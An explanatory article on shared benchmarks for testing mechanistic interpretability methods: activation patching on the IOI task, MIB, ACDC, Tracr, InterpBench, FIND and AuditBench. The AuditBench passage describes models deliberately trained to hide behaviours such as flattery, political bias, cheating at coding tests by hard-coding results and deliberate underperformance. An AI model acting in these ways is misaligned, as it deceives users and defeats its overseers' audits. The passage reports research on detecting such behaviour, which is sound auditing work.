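# Shared benchmarks and datasets for evaluating mechanistic interpretability methods

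## What interpretability methods claim and how they are compared

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. A researcher picks something a trained network does reliably and looks for the internal parts and signals that produce that behaviour. Researchers use several families of methods for this, which can give different answers for the same network. A shared benchmark gives everyone the same tasks, networks and scoring rules, so that different groups' scores are comparable.

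Given the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent language model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose it because a person can write down a procedure that solves it: list the names so far, strike out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model for practical reasons. The right answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), the sentences come from templates that vary in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to check against.

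### The model as a graph

The subject model is the network whose internals a method tries to explain. Wang and colleagues worked on GPT-2 small, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019 that is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, while MLP blocks transform the information at each position separately. Both read from a running vector of numbers at each position and add their results back into it. At the end, the model converts the last position's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

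Since every component adds its output to the same running vector, a late head can use the output of any earlier component. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every other that can use its output. A component may be a head, an MLP block or, at a finer grain, one dimension of a hidden vector (a list of numbers the model computes on the way to its output). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 small at 32,000.

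A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that is hypothesized to perform a task. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others pass that information to the end of the sentence, and a third group, the "name movers", attends to the names and copies the unrepeated one to the output. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks largely unexamined.

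### One patching experiment

Looking at a head's activations (the numbers it outputs) does not show that the head matters, because later parts of the model might not use them. Researchers therefore intervene with activation patching, in which they replace a component's activation with the value it takes on another input and see how the output changes. This other input, called the counterfactual input, is a version of the original prompt changed in a chosen respect. The steps below follow the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), with the IOI sentence in place of the paper's example.

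1. Write the two prompts. The original is the sentence about Mary and John. The counterfactual is "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to", in which no name repeats and no single ending is right.
2. Choose a component, say head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), at the last word.
3. Run the model on the counterfactual and save that head's output.
4. Run the model on the original, overwrite the head's output with the saved one, and let everything after it compute as usual.
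5. Take the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" in this patched run, and compare it with the same gap in an ordinary run.
6. Repeat for the other heads, and over many pairs of sentences.

*PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, breaks a single patch down into two prompts and three forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output.

The gap in step 5 is the logit difference. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI sentences, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". If the patch shrinks the gap towards zero, the answer depended on something the head was carrying.

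Their own experiment was slightly narrower than the one above. They put three random names into the counterfactual and let each patch reach the output only through paths that avoid other heads. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise, so in the intact model those two heads reduce the preference for the right answer. When the researchers disabled all the name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been doing the job took it over. So a patch that has no effect is weak evidence that a component has no role.

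Patching can also go from the original into the counterfactual, which tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can pick out different components. If the behaviour needs both of two heads, breaking either one disrupts it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and breaking one has no effect because the other still works.

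The choice of counterfactual matters as much, since patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Four versions of the IOI sentence show how widely the counterfactual can vary.

| Counterfactual input | Right ending | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to | none | no name repeats |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary | where the subject's name first stands |
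| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to | John | the subject's name and where it first stands |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to | John | the subject's name only |

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), generates all four patterns, among others, for every IOI sentence. A head that detects only that a person's name should come next would behave the same way in all four, so none of these patches would reveal it.

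### Two kinds of claim

Circuit localisation methods produce claims that particular parts of a model do a task. To test such a claim, researchers leave the proposed circuit as it is, replace the activations of everything outside it, and check whether the model still rates "Mary" as more likely than the other name. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit then reproduces the full model's behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, but such a score does not show what any head's output means.

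A featurisation claim is that a particular direction in a hidden vector carries a particular concept. Researchers study directions because a single dimension of the vector may respond to several unrelated things, and one concept may be spread over many dimensions. A featuriser is a function that rewrites the vector as features that may match concepts better than the raw dimensions do. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are featurisers that learn, without labels, to express a vector using a few active features out of many. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions that carry a concept the researcher has named.

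The concept comes from a proposed step-by-step account of the task. Each quantity in such an account is a causal variable, like the carried digit in addition. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues use two variables, the subject's name and the position where that name first appears. Wang and colleagues had found that four heads in the middle of their circuit send both signals to the name movers, and that the position signal has the larger effect. Patching the whole output of those heads swaps both signals at once. With a featuriser that separates the signals, a researcher can take only the position features from "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" and insert them into the original run. The name signal then still counts against "John", but the position signal counts against the first name, "Mary". The account predicts how much the preference for "Mary" should weaken, and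 the test compares that prediction with the measured logit difference.

A researcher can show that the four heads matter without knowing what they transmit, or find a direction for position without knowing which other components take part. MIB therefore has a separate track, with its own scores, for each kind of claim.

### Comparison before shared benchmarks

In their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) complained that most studies used ad hoc evaluations, which made progress hard to measure. Papers typically tested a new method or metric on one or two tasks in one or two models. In the earlier studies that Conmy and colleagues collected, the metric was the logit difference for IOI but a difference in probability for Greater-Than, a task in which the model continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In *Transformer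 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the patching procedures of seven earlier works and found no two alike. The procedures differed in whether they replaced whole heads or single connections, and in whether they inserted an average activation or the activation from a particular prompt.

Miller and colleagues showed on the IOI circuit that these details can greatly change the score. The 87% came from replacing whole heads with averages, at word positions that the circuit specifies. When they kept the same circuit but replaced connections instead of heads, the median score rose well above 100%, which means that the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Other settings gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit favoured "John".

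Suppose a second group publishes a new method, uses it to find a different IOI circuit, and reports 95% after replacing connections. This result can't be ranked against the older circuit's 87%, which was measured by replacing whole heads. The older circuit also scores higher when the test replaces connections, possibly higher than the new one, and nobody knows what the new circuit would score if the test replaced whole heads. If the second group had studied Greater-Than instead, the papers would not even have a task or a unit in common.

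Settling such a question requires rerunning both methods under the same procedure. Conmy and colleagues did this on a modest scale, comparing three search methods on five tasks for which a circuit was already available. These served as the reference circuits against which candidates were compared. Their own algorithm performed best on three of the five tasks, but they reported that all the methods were very sensitive to the choice of counterfactual inputs, so a different choice might have changed the ranking.

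### What a shared benchmark fixes

A shared benchmark fixes these choices for every paper. MIB gives everyone the same four tasks, including IOI, and the same openly available models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with its counterfactual inputs. MIB requires this pairing because the counterfactual does much to define the task. If it swaps in a random name, a circuit can succeed by preferring "Mary" to that random name rather than to "John".

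A shared benchmark also scores every method the same way. This matters because even a simple measure like GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI varies with how it is measured. In MIB it is 92% when the model may output any token and 100% when it only has to rank the two names, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% on its own set of prompts.

Finally, a benchmark must fix its test items. MIB has a public test set for quick trials and a private one that only the organisers can use to score submissions. The IOI sentences in the private set use names and objects that never occur in the public data, so a method gains no advantage there from having adapted to familiar names. Entrants upload their circuits or featurisers, which they may find by any method.

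Fixing these choices makes scores comparable but doesn't make the choices right, and Miller and colleagues doubt that a right choice exists for some of them. For example, setting activations outside the circuit to zero forces the circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next, while replacing those activations with averages over similar sentences leaves these components out. Either kind of IOI circuit is reasonable to look for, and a benchmark's organisers choose one for everyone who uses it.

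### Grading the method and grading the model

Most AI benchmarks measure what a model can do. ARC, for example, tests models on grade-school science questions. Llama-3.1 8B answers 93% of the easier ones correctly, and GPT-2 small answers 3%. MIB uses the same questions to compare interpretability methods, so these percentages only help decide which models are worth studying. A model that cannot do a task has no working mechanism for a method to find, so MIB leaves GPT-2 small out of its circuit comparison on ARC.

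MIB scores interpretability methods, not the models they are applied to. One of its measures is the distance between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's, where 0 is best. On the easier ARC questions with Llama, random circuits scored 0.74 and circuits found by EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.11. EAP-IG-inputs uses gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to the activations) to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which avoids running every patch. A more accurate model does not guarantee the method a better score. On IOI, Llama produces the right name 71% of the time and the much smaller Qwen-2.5 0.5B does so 99% of the time, yet EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.01 on Llama and 0.02 on Qwen.

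The answer key for a capability benchmark contains "Mary", which any reader can confirm. For a circuit method, the key would have to list the components that GPT-2 small really uses, but nobody knows for certain which components a network uses when it learned the task by itself. Ground truth, a mechanism known to be in the model, exists only where somebody built the model or trained it to contain that mechanism. For other models, the nearest substitute is a published reference circuit. Even the most studied one, the IOI circuit, is incomplete, because Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

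## Choosing what counts as the right answer

Benchmark builders have to decide what to compare a method's output with before they write any prompts. Researchers have used four kinds of reference answer. The more certain they can be that the answer describes the model's mechanism correctly, the less that model tends to resemble the language models people want to understand.

| What counts as the right answer | What it can settle | What it costs | When to choose it |
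|---|---|---|---|
| A circuit that earlier researchers published | Whether a method agrees with them | Expert work on every task, for an answer that may have gaps | To see if a method recovers known findings in a naturally trained model |
| A mechanism or function that somebody built | Whether a method finds it | Small or artificial subjects | To count a method's errors, or to debug a new one |
| A behaviour trained into a language model | Whether a tool helps an investigator notice it | Many models to train and many investigations to run | To test practical use, for example in safety audits |
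| None, only the measured effects of interventions | Whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour | No proof that the circuit is the model's own mechanism | For models whose mechanisms nobody knows |

### Circuits that researchers have published

Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery as a classification task, using published circuits as the right answers. A method has to classify each edge in the model's graph as inside or outside the reference circuit.

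Their own algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each component, it tries removing each incoming edge in turn by patching it from the counterfactual input. If the model's predictions barely change, ACDC leaves the edge out. The user sets the threshold for "barely", and a higher threshold produces a smaller circuit.

For each threshold, the researchers calculated the share of reference edges that ACDC found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random guessing. The researchers did the same for subnetwork probing (SP), which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and for HISP, which ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their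 importance.

On IOI, ACDC scored 0.869, SP 0.823 and HISP 0.789 when the effect of each change was measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. With logit difference as the measure, ACDC fell to 0.589 and HISP scored highest at 0.836. The table gives ACDC's AUC for each task under both measures, with removed edges replaced by either counterfactual activations or zeros.

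| Task | Counterfactual, KL | Counterfactual, task's own metric | Zeros, KL | Zeros, task's own metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Fraction of "x" (built-in mechanism) | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list (built-in mechanism) | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

In the Docstring task, a small model with four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks completes the documentation of a Python function.

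These scores are only as reliable as the reference circuits, each of which was partly guesswork. Wang and colleagues had described groups of heads rather than individual edges, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next and added connections for the MLP blocks, for a total of 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, they left out many of the published connections because those alone would have made up more than half of the circuit. The researchers who proposed the Docstring circuit had no software for testing single edges, so its 37 edges were the ones they thought mattered most.

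A circuit found by people can also lack components that nobody examined. At a low threshold, ACDC added heads 9.2 and 11.11 to the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had not listed either head, so the heads' edges count as mistakes in the ROC score, but the heads may be real parts of the mechanism. On Docstring, ACDC found a head that was missing from the eight-head circuit the original researchers had evaluated, though they later added it themselves.

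*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) checked the IOI circuit by patching each component of GPT-2 small over 10,000 sentences. Patching some components outside the published circuit changed the answer more often than patching some inside it. Patching the MLP block in the first layer, which Wang and colleagues had not studied, changed it nearly every time.

Human researchers notice things that an automated search misses. The published IOI circuit includes two heads that make the right answer less likely. ACDC never found them when it searched for a high logit difference, because removing them raises that difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. An answer key produced by a search algorithm would probably have left them out.

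Conmy and colleagues concede that their answer key is not fully reliable. A method that scores far below the others has probably missed something that careful people found, but a gap of a few hundredths between two methods could come from errors in the key.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

A more reliable way to get an answer key is to write the mechanism oneself. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. Others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

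One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. It first marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if not, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr compiles the program in six steps.

1. Draw the program as a graph with a node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each node can take. The list is finite because the alphabet and the input length are.
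3. Translate each node separately, using a library of hand-built blocks. Marking becomes an MLP block and averaging becomes an attention head.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the running vector, which no other variable may use.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled model's running vector has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve represent the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. The architecture also requires an attention layer before the marking step and an MLP block after the averaging step, but both do nothing. The role of each component is therefore known exactly.

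Tracr models look very different from models that learn from data. Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and that no two variables share dimensions. Trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Tracr weights are so orderly that another network can learn to turn them back into programs. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to do this in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote did the same thing as the original.

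Compiled models can mislead someone designing a method. Replacing removed edges with zeros raised ACDC's AUC from 0.200 to 1.000 on the list-reversing model, but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.539 on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Someone who tuned ACDC only on compiled models would have chosen zeros, and it would then have done little better than guessing on IOI.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more natural by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, so that variables have to share them. Gupta and colleagues object that this doesn't change the models' structure, which still includes components that output nothing.

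### Training a transformer to follow a program

InterpBench keeps Tracr's programs but trains the weights by gradient descent. Its training method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), uses the compiled Tracr model and a second transformer with the same number of layers but more heads, up to four per layer. Before training, Gupta and colleagues assigned each working component of the Tracr model to a component in the same layer of the new one, choosing the heads at random. Training has to stop the leftover heads from influencing the answer.

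Training uses pairs of inputs. Suppose that the original is a, x, b, x and the counterfactual is x, x, a, b.

1. Patch the marking step of the Tracr model with its value on the counterfactual. The marks become 1, 1, 0, 0, so the output becomes 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2. Patch the assigned MLP block of the new transformer in the same way, and adjust its weights so that its output moves towards those four numbers.
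2. Patch a spare head of the new transformer with its value on the counterfactual. The right output is still 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Adjust the weights to reduce any departure from it.
3. Run the new transformer on the original without patching, and adjust the weights towards the right output.

Let P(M, b, s, V) be the output of model M on the original input b when component V takes its value from the counterfactual input s. H is the Tracr model, L is the new transformer, and y is the right output for b. Training minimizes three losses, summed over pairs of inputs.

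| Loss | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | Loss( P(H, b, s, V), P(L, b, s, V′) ), where V′ is the component assigned to V | The assigned parts do the right job |
| Strictness | Loss( y, P(L, b, s, U) ), where U is a spare component | The spare parts do not affect the answer |
| Behaviour | Loss( y, L(b) ) | The model solves the task |

"Loss" here is the usual measure of error for the task, such as the squared difference for fractions.

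An earlier method, interchange intervention training (IIT), lacks the strictness loss and never patches the spare components during training, so they can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues trained models with both methods and found that patching spare components often changed the output of the IIT models. In the 16 SIIT models they studied most closely, patching any one spare component changed the output at most 9% of the time. In 11 of the 16, patching any one circuit component changed the output every time.

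The full collection has 86 models. GPT-4 helped write the programs for 26 of them, and another 59 programs come from an existing set, TracrBench. The programs do tasks such as removing repeated tokens, spotting spam by its keywords, or checking whether a number is prime. The last model follows a simplified IOI circuit that finds the repeated name, passes its position on, and raises the scores of the other names. It has six layers of four heads. Training a model usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor, so the method needs little compute if somebody can write the program.

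Gupta and colleagues later added 69 models, for which they patched about half of the spare components at once instead of one at a time. Otherwise, a spare component may learn to step in only when another one fails, much as other heads in GPT-2 small took over from the disabled name movers.

### How certain and how realistic the trained models are

The built-in circuits passed the kind of test used in training. Gupta and colleagues also ran harsher tests. In one, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages at once and checked how often the output was still right. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% in the 14 classification models. In the model that computes the fraction of "x", no output came within 0.05 of the right value, although 84% came within 0.25. In another test, they set single components to zero. In one model, half of the components outside the circuit changed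 the output at least 75% of the time when zeroed.

Gupta and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that replacing many activations at once can push a model into states that don't occur in normal use, and many researchers already distrust patching with zeros. The second is that the circuits may not be entirely correct. Either way, anyone scoring methods on InterpBench should use the interventions from its training, because even the official circuit can fail under others.

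InterpBench measured realism by comparing SIIT and Tracr models with ordinary transformers of the same size trained on the same tasks. For the fraction task, it compared the spread of the weights, where a divergence of 0 means an identical spread. The divergence from the ordinary model was 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the Tracr model. For several tasks, it also ran ACDC at many thresholds, removed the parts ACDC rejected, and recorded how accuracy fell. The correlation with the ordinary models was 0.80 for SIIT and 0.57 for Tracr.

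On both counts, SIIT models are much closer than Tracr models to networks that learned the task freely. But those freely trained networks were also tiny and performed a single task, so the comparison gives no evidence about whether SIIT models resemble a language model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which draws on the collection, describes the models only as "claimed to be more realistic" than Tracr's.

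Because each of the 16 models has a known circuit, Gupta and colleagues could compare discovery methods by the same ROC score as before. (MIB includes one InterpBench-style model for the same purpose.) They tested ACDC, SP on components, SP on edges, and two versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient-based family that includes EAP-IG-inputs. EAP-IG is the version that averages gradients over several points. The effect size in the table is the chance that ACDC scores higher than the other method on randomly drawn models, so 0.5 means no difference.

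| ACDC against | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| SP on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| SP on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the component version of SP. Conmy and colleagues had been unable to separate ACDC from SP with their five tasks, so the larger set of known circuits helped distinguish the methods. The result for SP on edges is much weaker. Its p-value is below the usual 0.05 cut-off, but the researchers ran ten comparisons, and the difference is smaller than the one for EAP-IG, which they count as a tie.

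### The objection to planted mechanisms

Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the gradients in SIIT models were very small, possibly because training had continued until the models were perfect. EAP and SP, which performed worse, depend on gradients, so the ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the models. Both methods might do better in a naturally trained model with larger gradients.

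More generally, the objection is that researchers who train a model in a realistic way can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they know which algorithm it uses, but the result depends on how realistic the forced training was and whether a model would ever learn that algorithm by itself. Capability benchmarks don't have this problem, because their answers don't depend on the model's training. On this view, a higher score on InterpBench isn't enough to show progress in understanding models.

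Supporters of built models reply that nothing else offers certainty about the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, a false but plausible circuit can go unnoticed for years because there is no known mechanism to check it against, while in a built model researchers can see the error at once. Researchers can also make built models more realistic, as the step from Tracr to SIIT shows. Both sides tend to agree that testing methods on known mechanisms is worth doing, but they differ on how far to trust the score.

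Gupta and colleagues defend their small models as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in these models won't find a faithful one in a leading language model. That would follow if the small models were easier in every respect, but their tiny gradients suggest they are not. A failure on InterpBench is therefore a reason to look for the cause before rejecting the method, while a success shows that the method can find a mechanism when there is only one to find. The models have too few features to test SAEs meaningfully, and Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out.

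### Known functions for automated interpreters

Some interpretability methods produce a description instead of a circuit. A language model looks at how a component responds to different inputs and writes a description such as "responds to words about plants". *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests such descriptions on more than 2,000 functions built with known definitions.

A thousand of the functions work on numbers and a thousand on strings of letters. The rest imitate parts of a language model, for example by scoring how closely a word relates to a topic or mapping a country to its capital. Many functions add noise to their output, combine two simpler rules, or break down for some inputs. For example, one gives the capital of every country outside South America but returns "undefined" for those inside it.

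The method under test must describe the function in words or code without access to its definition, using only inputs it chooses and the outputs it observes. For numeric functions, the benchmark runs the submitted code and accepts it if the squared error is below a tenth of the function's mean square. For string functions, the code must produce exactly the right output on test strings. For descriptions in words, the benchmark gives a second language model the description and three input–output pairs, and the model must pick the pair that belongs to the function.

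Schwettmann and colleagues also built an agent that designs its own experiments and revises its description of a function as results come in. It beat the methods that work from a fixed set of examples, but the best version failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often described a function's general rule but missed the exception. That figure comes from 2023 language models, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

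The correct answers in FIND are slightly uncertain for the functions about topics and facts, because a language model, Vicuna-13B, simulates those functions by following instructions in its prompt. Vicuna-13B gave words that belong to a topic an average score of 0.85, and unrelated words 0.08. A larger limitation is that the interpreter sees only inputs and outputs, so FIND has no circuits to find. FIND is useful for testing an automated labeller before trusting its labels for a real model's components, but not for testing a localisation method.

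### Language models with a planted behaviour

Each subject in InterpBench and FIND performs one small task. To test tools on a full language model, researchers can plant a behaviour in the model, without knowing the mechanism that produces it, and test whether a tool helps an investigator discover the behaviour.

Auditing began as a game between human teams. In one game from 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In another from that year, investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes both games and notes that human auditors are scarce and that a team can't play again once it has learned the answer. Another 2025 project had already replaced the humans with AI agents, but it had only one model to investigate.

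AuditBench supplies 56 models with planted behaviours. Most of its results concern versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. One model flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the model to conceal it to one of two degrees, which gives four versions of each behaviour.

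The investigator is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the subject model, and in each trial it may have one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model checks whether any are right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for every model and tool, so comparing 13 set-ups on 56 models takes more than 11,000 investigations.

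With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, such as the beginnings of texts for the subject model to continue, and did not examine the subject model's internals.

The internal tools did less well. They included SAEs, "activation oracles" (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words), and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden vectors to change the model's behaviour. On the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and concealed the behaviour less well, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger concealment, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Steering towards honesty made results worse overall because steered models often output false confessions, which misled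 the agent.

SAEs helped little on average but made a large difference in one case. One model argued against AI regulation, and the agent caught it in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. SAE features, some of which concerned AI governance, raised this to 8 of 16, but one of the prompting tools raised it to 15.

SAE features can be informative despite this result. On a model that cheats at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected results, the SAE produced features about the input format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Because AuditBench scores the tool and the agent together, a better agent could change the ranking. The benchmark is a good test of whether a tool is useful today, but it doesn't reliably show whether the tool's output is correct.

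Researchers also need to check that a model shows the behaviour it was trained to have. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all their Llama models show the planted behaviour more than the original model does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter, preregistered standard for AuditBench models. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Of the 13 models screened, 7 passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the problem may be the model rather than the tool.

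Scoring can also miss correct findings. The original Llama has quirks of its own, and an agent that correctly reports one gets no credit because nobody planted it. Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on a narrow topic changes only a small, readable part of a model's internals, while a fault that develops in ordinary training could be more spread out.

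### Measured effects without an answer key

Methods can also be compared without an answer key. Conmy and colleagues did this for induction, the task of continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, as when a model completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They had no complete reference circuit, so for each circuit a method proposed, they measured the number of edges and the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. Lower is better for both. Above 20 edges, ACDC had a slight advantage over SP and HISP.

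Measuring a circuit by its effects works for any model and any task with suitable prompts, and it doesn't penalize a method for finding a better circuit than earlier researchers did. On Docstring, one of ACDC's circuits had 258 edges and a divergence of 0.33 from the full model, while the published circuit had 37 edges and a divergence of 1.1. The ROC score counts most of the extra edges as errors, but judged by its effects, the larger circuit is a closer match to the full model.

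The choice of effect still matters. When Conmy and colleagues searched for IOI circuits with a high logit difference, some of the circuits they found scored above 15, while the full model scored about 4. Such a circuit is better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain. A benchmark without an answer key therefore has to score circuits on how closely they match the full model, not on how well they do the task.

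Even a close match does not prove that the model works the way the circuit does, since very different circuits can match equally well. As a partial safeguard, Conmy and colleagues also ran each method on a copy of the network with shuffled weights, which contains no induction mechanism to find. All the methods matched the trained network's behaviour much more closely than the shuffled network's. But with zero patching, HISP and SP also partly matched the shuffled network's behaviour, which suggests that they are more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

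## Writing the prompts and choosing the models

MIB includes one model with a built-in circuit. For its other models, it relies on the measured effects of interventions, so the meaning of a score depends largely on the prompts and their counterfactuals. Mueller and colleagues had to choose tasks, write prompts, pair each prompt with counterfactual inputs, and then exclude items and models that would not give meaningful scores.

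### The four tasks

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and multiple-choice questions and ARC because researchers had not. Methods refined on the same few tasks may work well only on those tasks, so a gain on an unfamiliar task is better evidence of progress.

The IOI prompts combine 43 sentence templates with 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. The researchers divided all of these among the four data splits, so no two splits share a template, name, object or place.

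In the arithmetic task, the model adds or subtracts one- or two-digit numbers. The prompts use six phrasings, from "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" to "13 + 25 =", so that a circuit can't succeed by handling only one of them.

The multiple-choice questions contain their own answers. One asks "A box is brown. What color is a box?" and lists four colours labelled A to D. The model only has to find "brown" in the list and output the right letter, without knowing anything about boxes. ARC's questions, such as how a tiger gets its stripes, use the same format but also require scientific knowledge. With both tasks, researchers can test whether a method that handles the format still works on harder questions.

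BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each split.

| Dataset | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
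| ARC, easier questions | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC, harder questions | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Researchers find circuits on the training items and adjust their method's settings on the validation items. MIB also includes RAVEL, a set of prompts about cities, but only for testing featurisers. The IOI test figures are slightly uncertain, because Mueller and colleagues also report generating 10,000 sentences for every split, including the test sets.

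Templates can produce almost any number of IOI sentences, but the colour questions are harder to write in large numbers because they need objects with a typical colour, such as bananas. With only 50 test items, each answer changes a model's accuracy by two percentage points, and an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of about four points. Small differences between methods on this task could easily be due to chance.

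### How the counterfactual defines the task

MIB evaluates a circuit by running the model on the original prompt while replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from the counterfactual prompt. It then measures how much higher the model's output is for the original prompt's correct answer than for the counterfactual's. Changing the counterfactual can therefore change what the circuit has to do.

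In the usual sentence about Mary and John, John is the giver and the correct answer is "Mary". If the counterfactual is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", the competing answer is "John". Both prompts contain the same two names, so the circuit can favour "Mary" only if it carries information about which name occurs twice.

If the counterfactual is "When Max and Fred went to the store, Fred gave an apple to", the competing answer is "Max", and the circuit can favour "Mary" just by carrying the names from the original prompt. It could leave out the heads that detect the repeated position, because the first name in the list is the right answer in both prompts and activations from outside the circuit already supply that information.

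Mueller and colleagues wrote eight counterfactuals for each IOI sentence. They score circuits with the counterfactual in which a third person, such as Bob, gives the apple. No name repeats in that prompt, so the circuit has to supply the information about which name is repeated in the original, and the natural comparison is between the original's two names.

### Two pairs for one question

The multiple-choice items show how a pair can isolate one step of a task. One item contains the statement that salmon meat is pink, followed by a question about the meat's colour. The table gives the original options and three changed versions from MIB.

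| Version | First option | Second option | Third option | Fourth option | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. gray | B. black | C. white | D. pink | D |
| Answer moved | A. gray | B. black | C. pink | D. white | C |
| New letters | E. gray | Z. black | F. white | L. pink | L |
| Both changes | E. gray | Z. black | F. pink | L. white | F |

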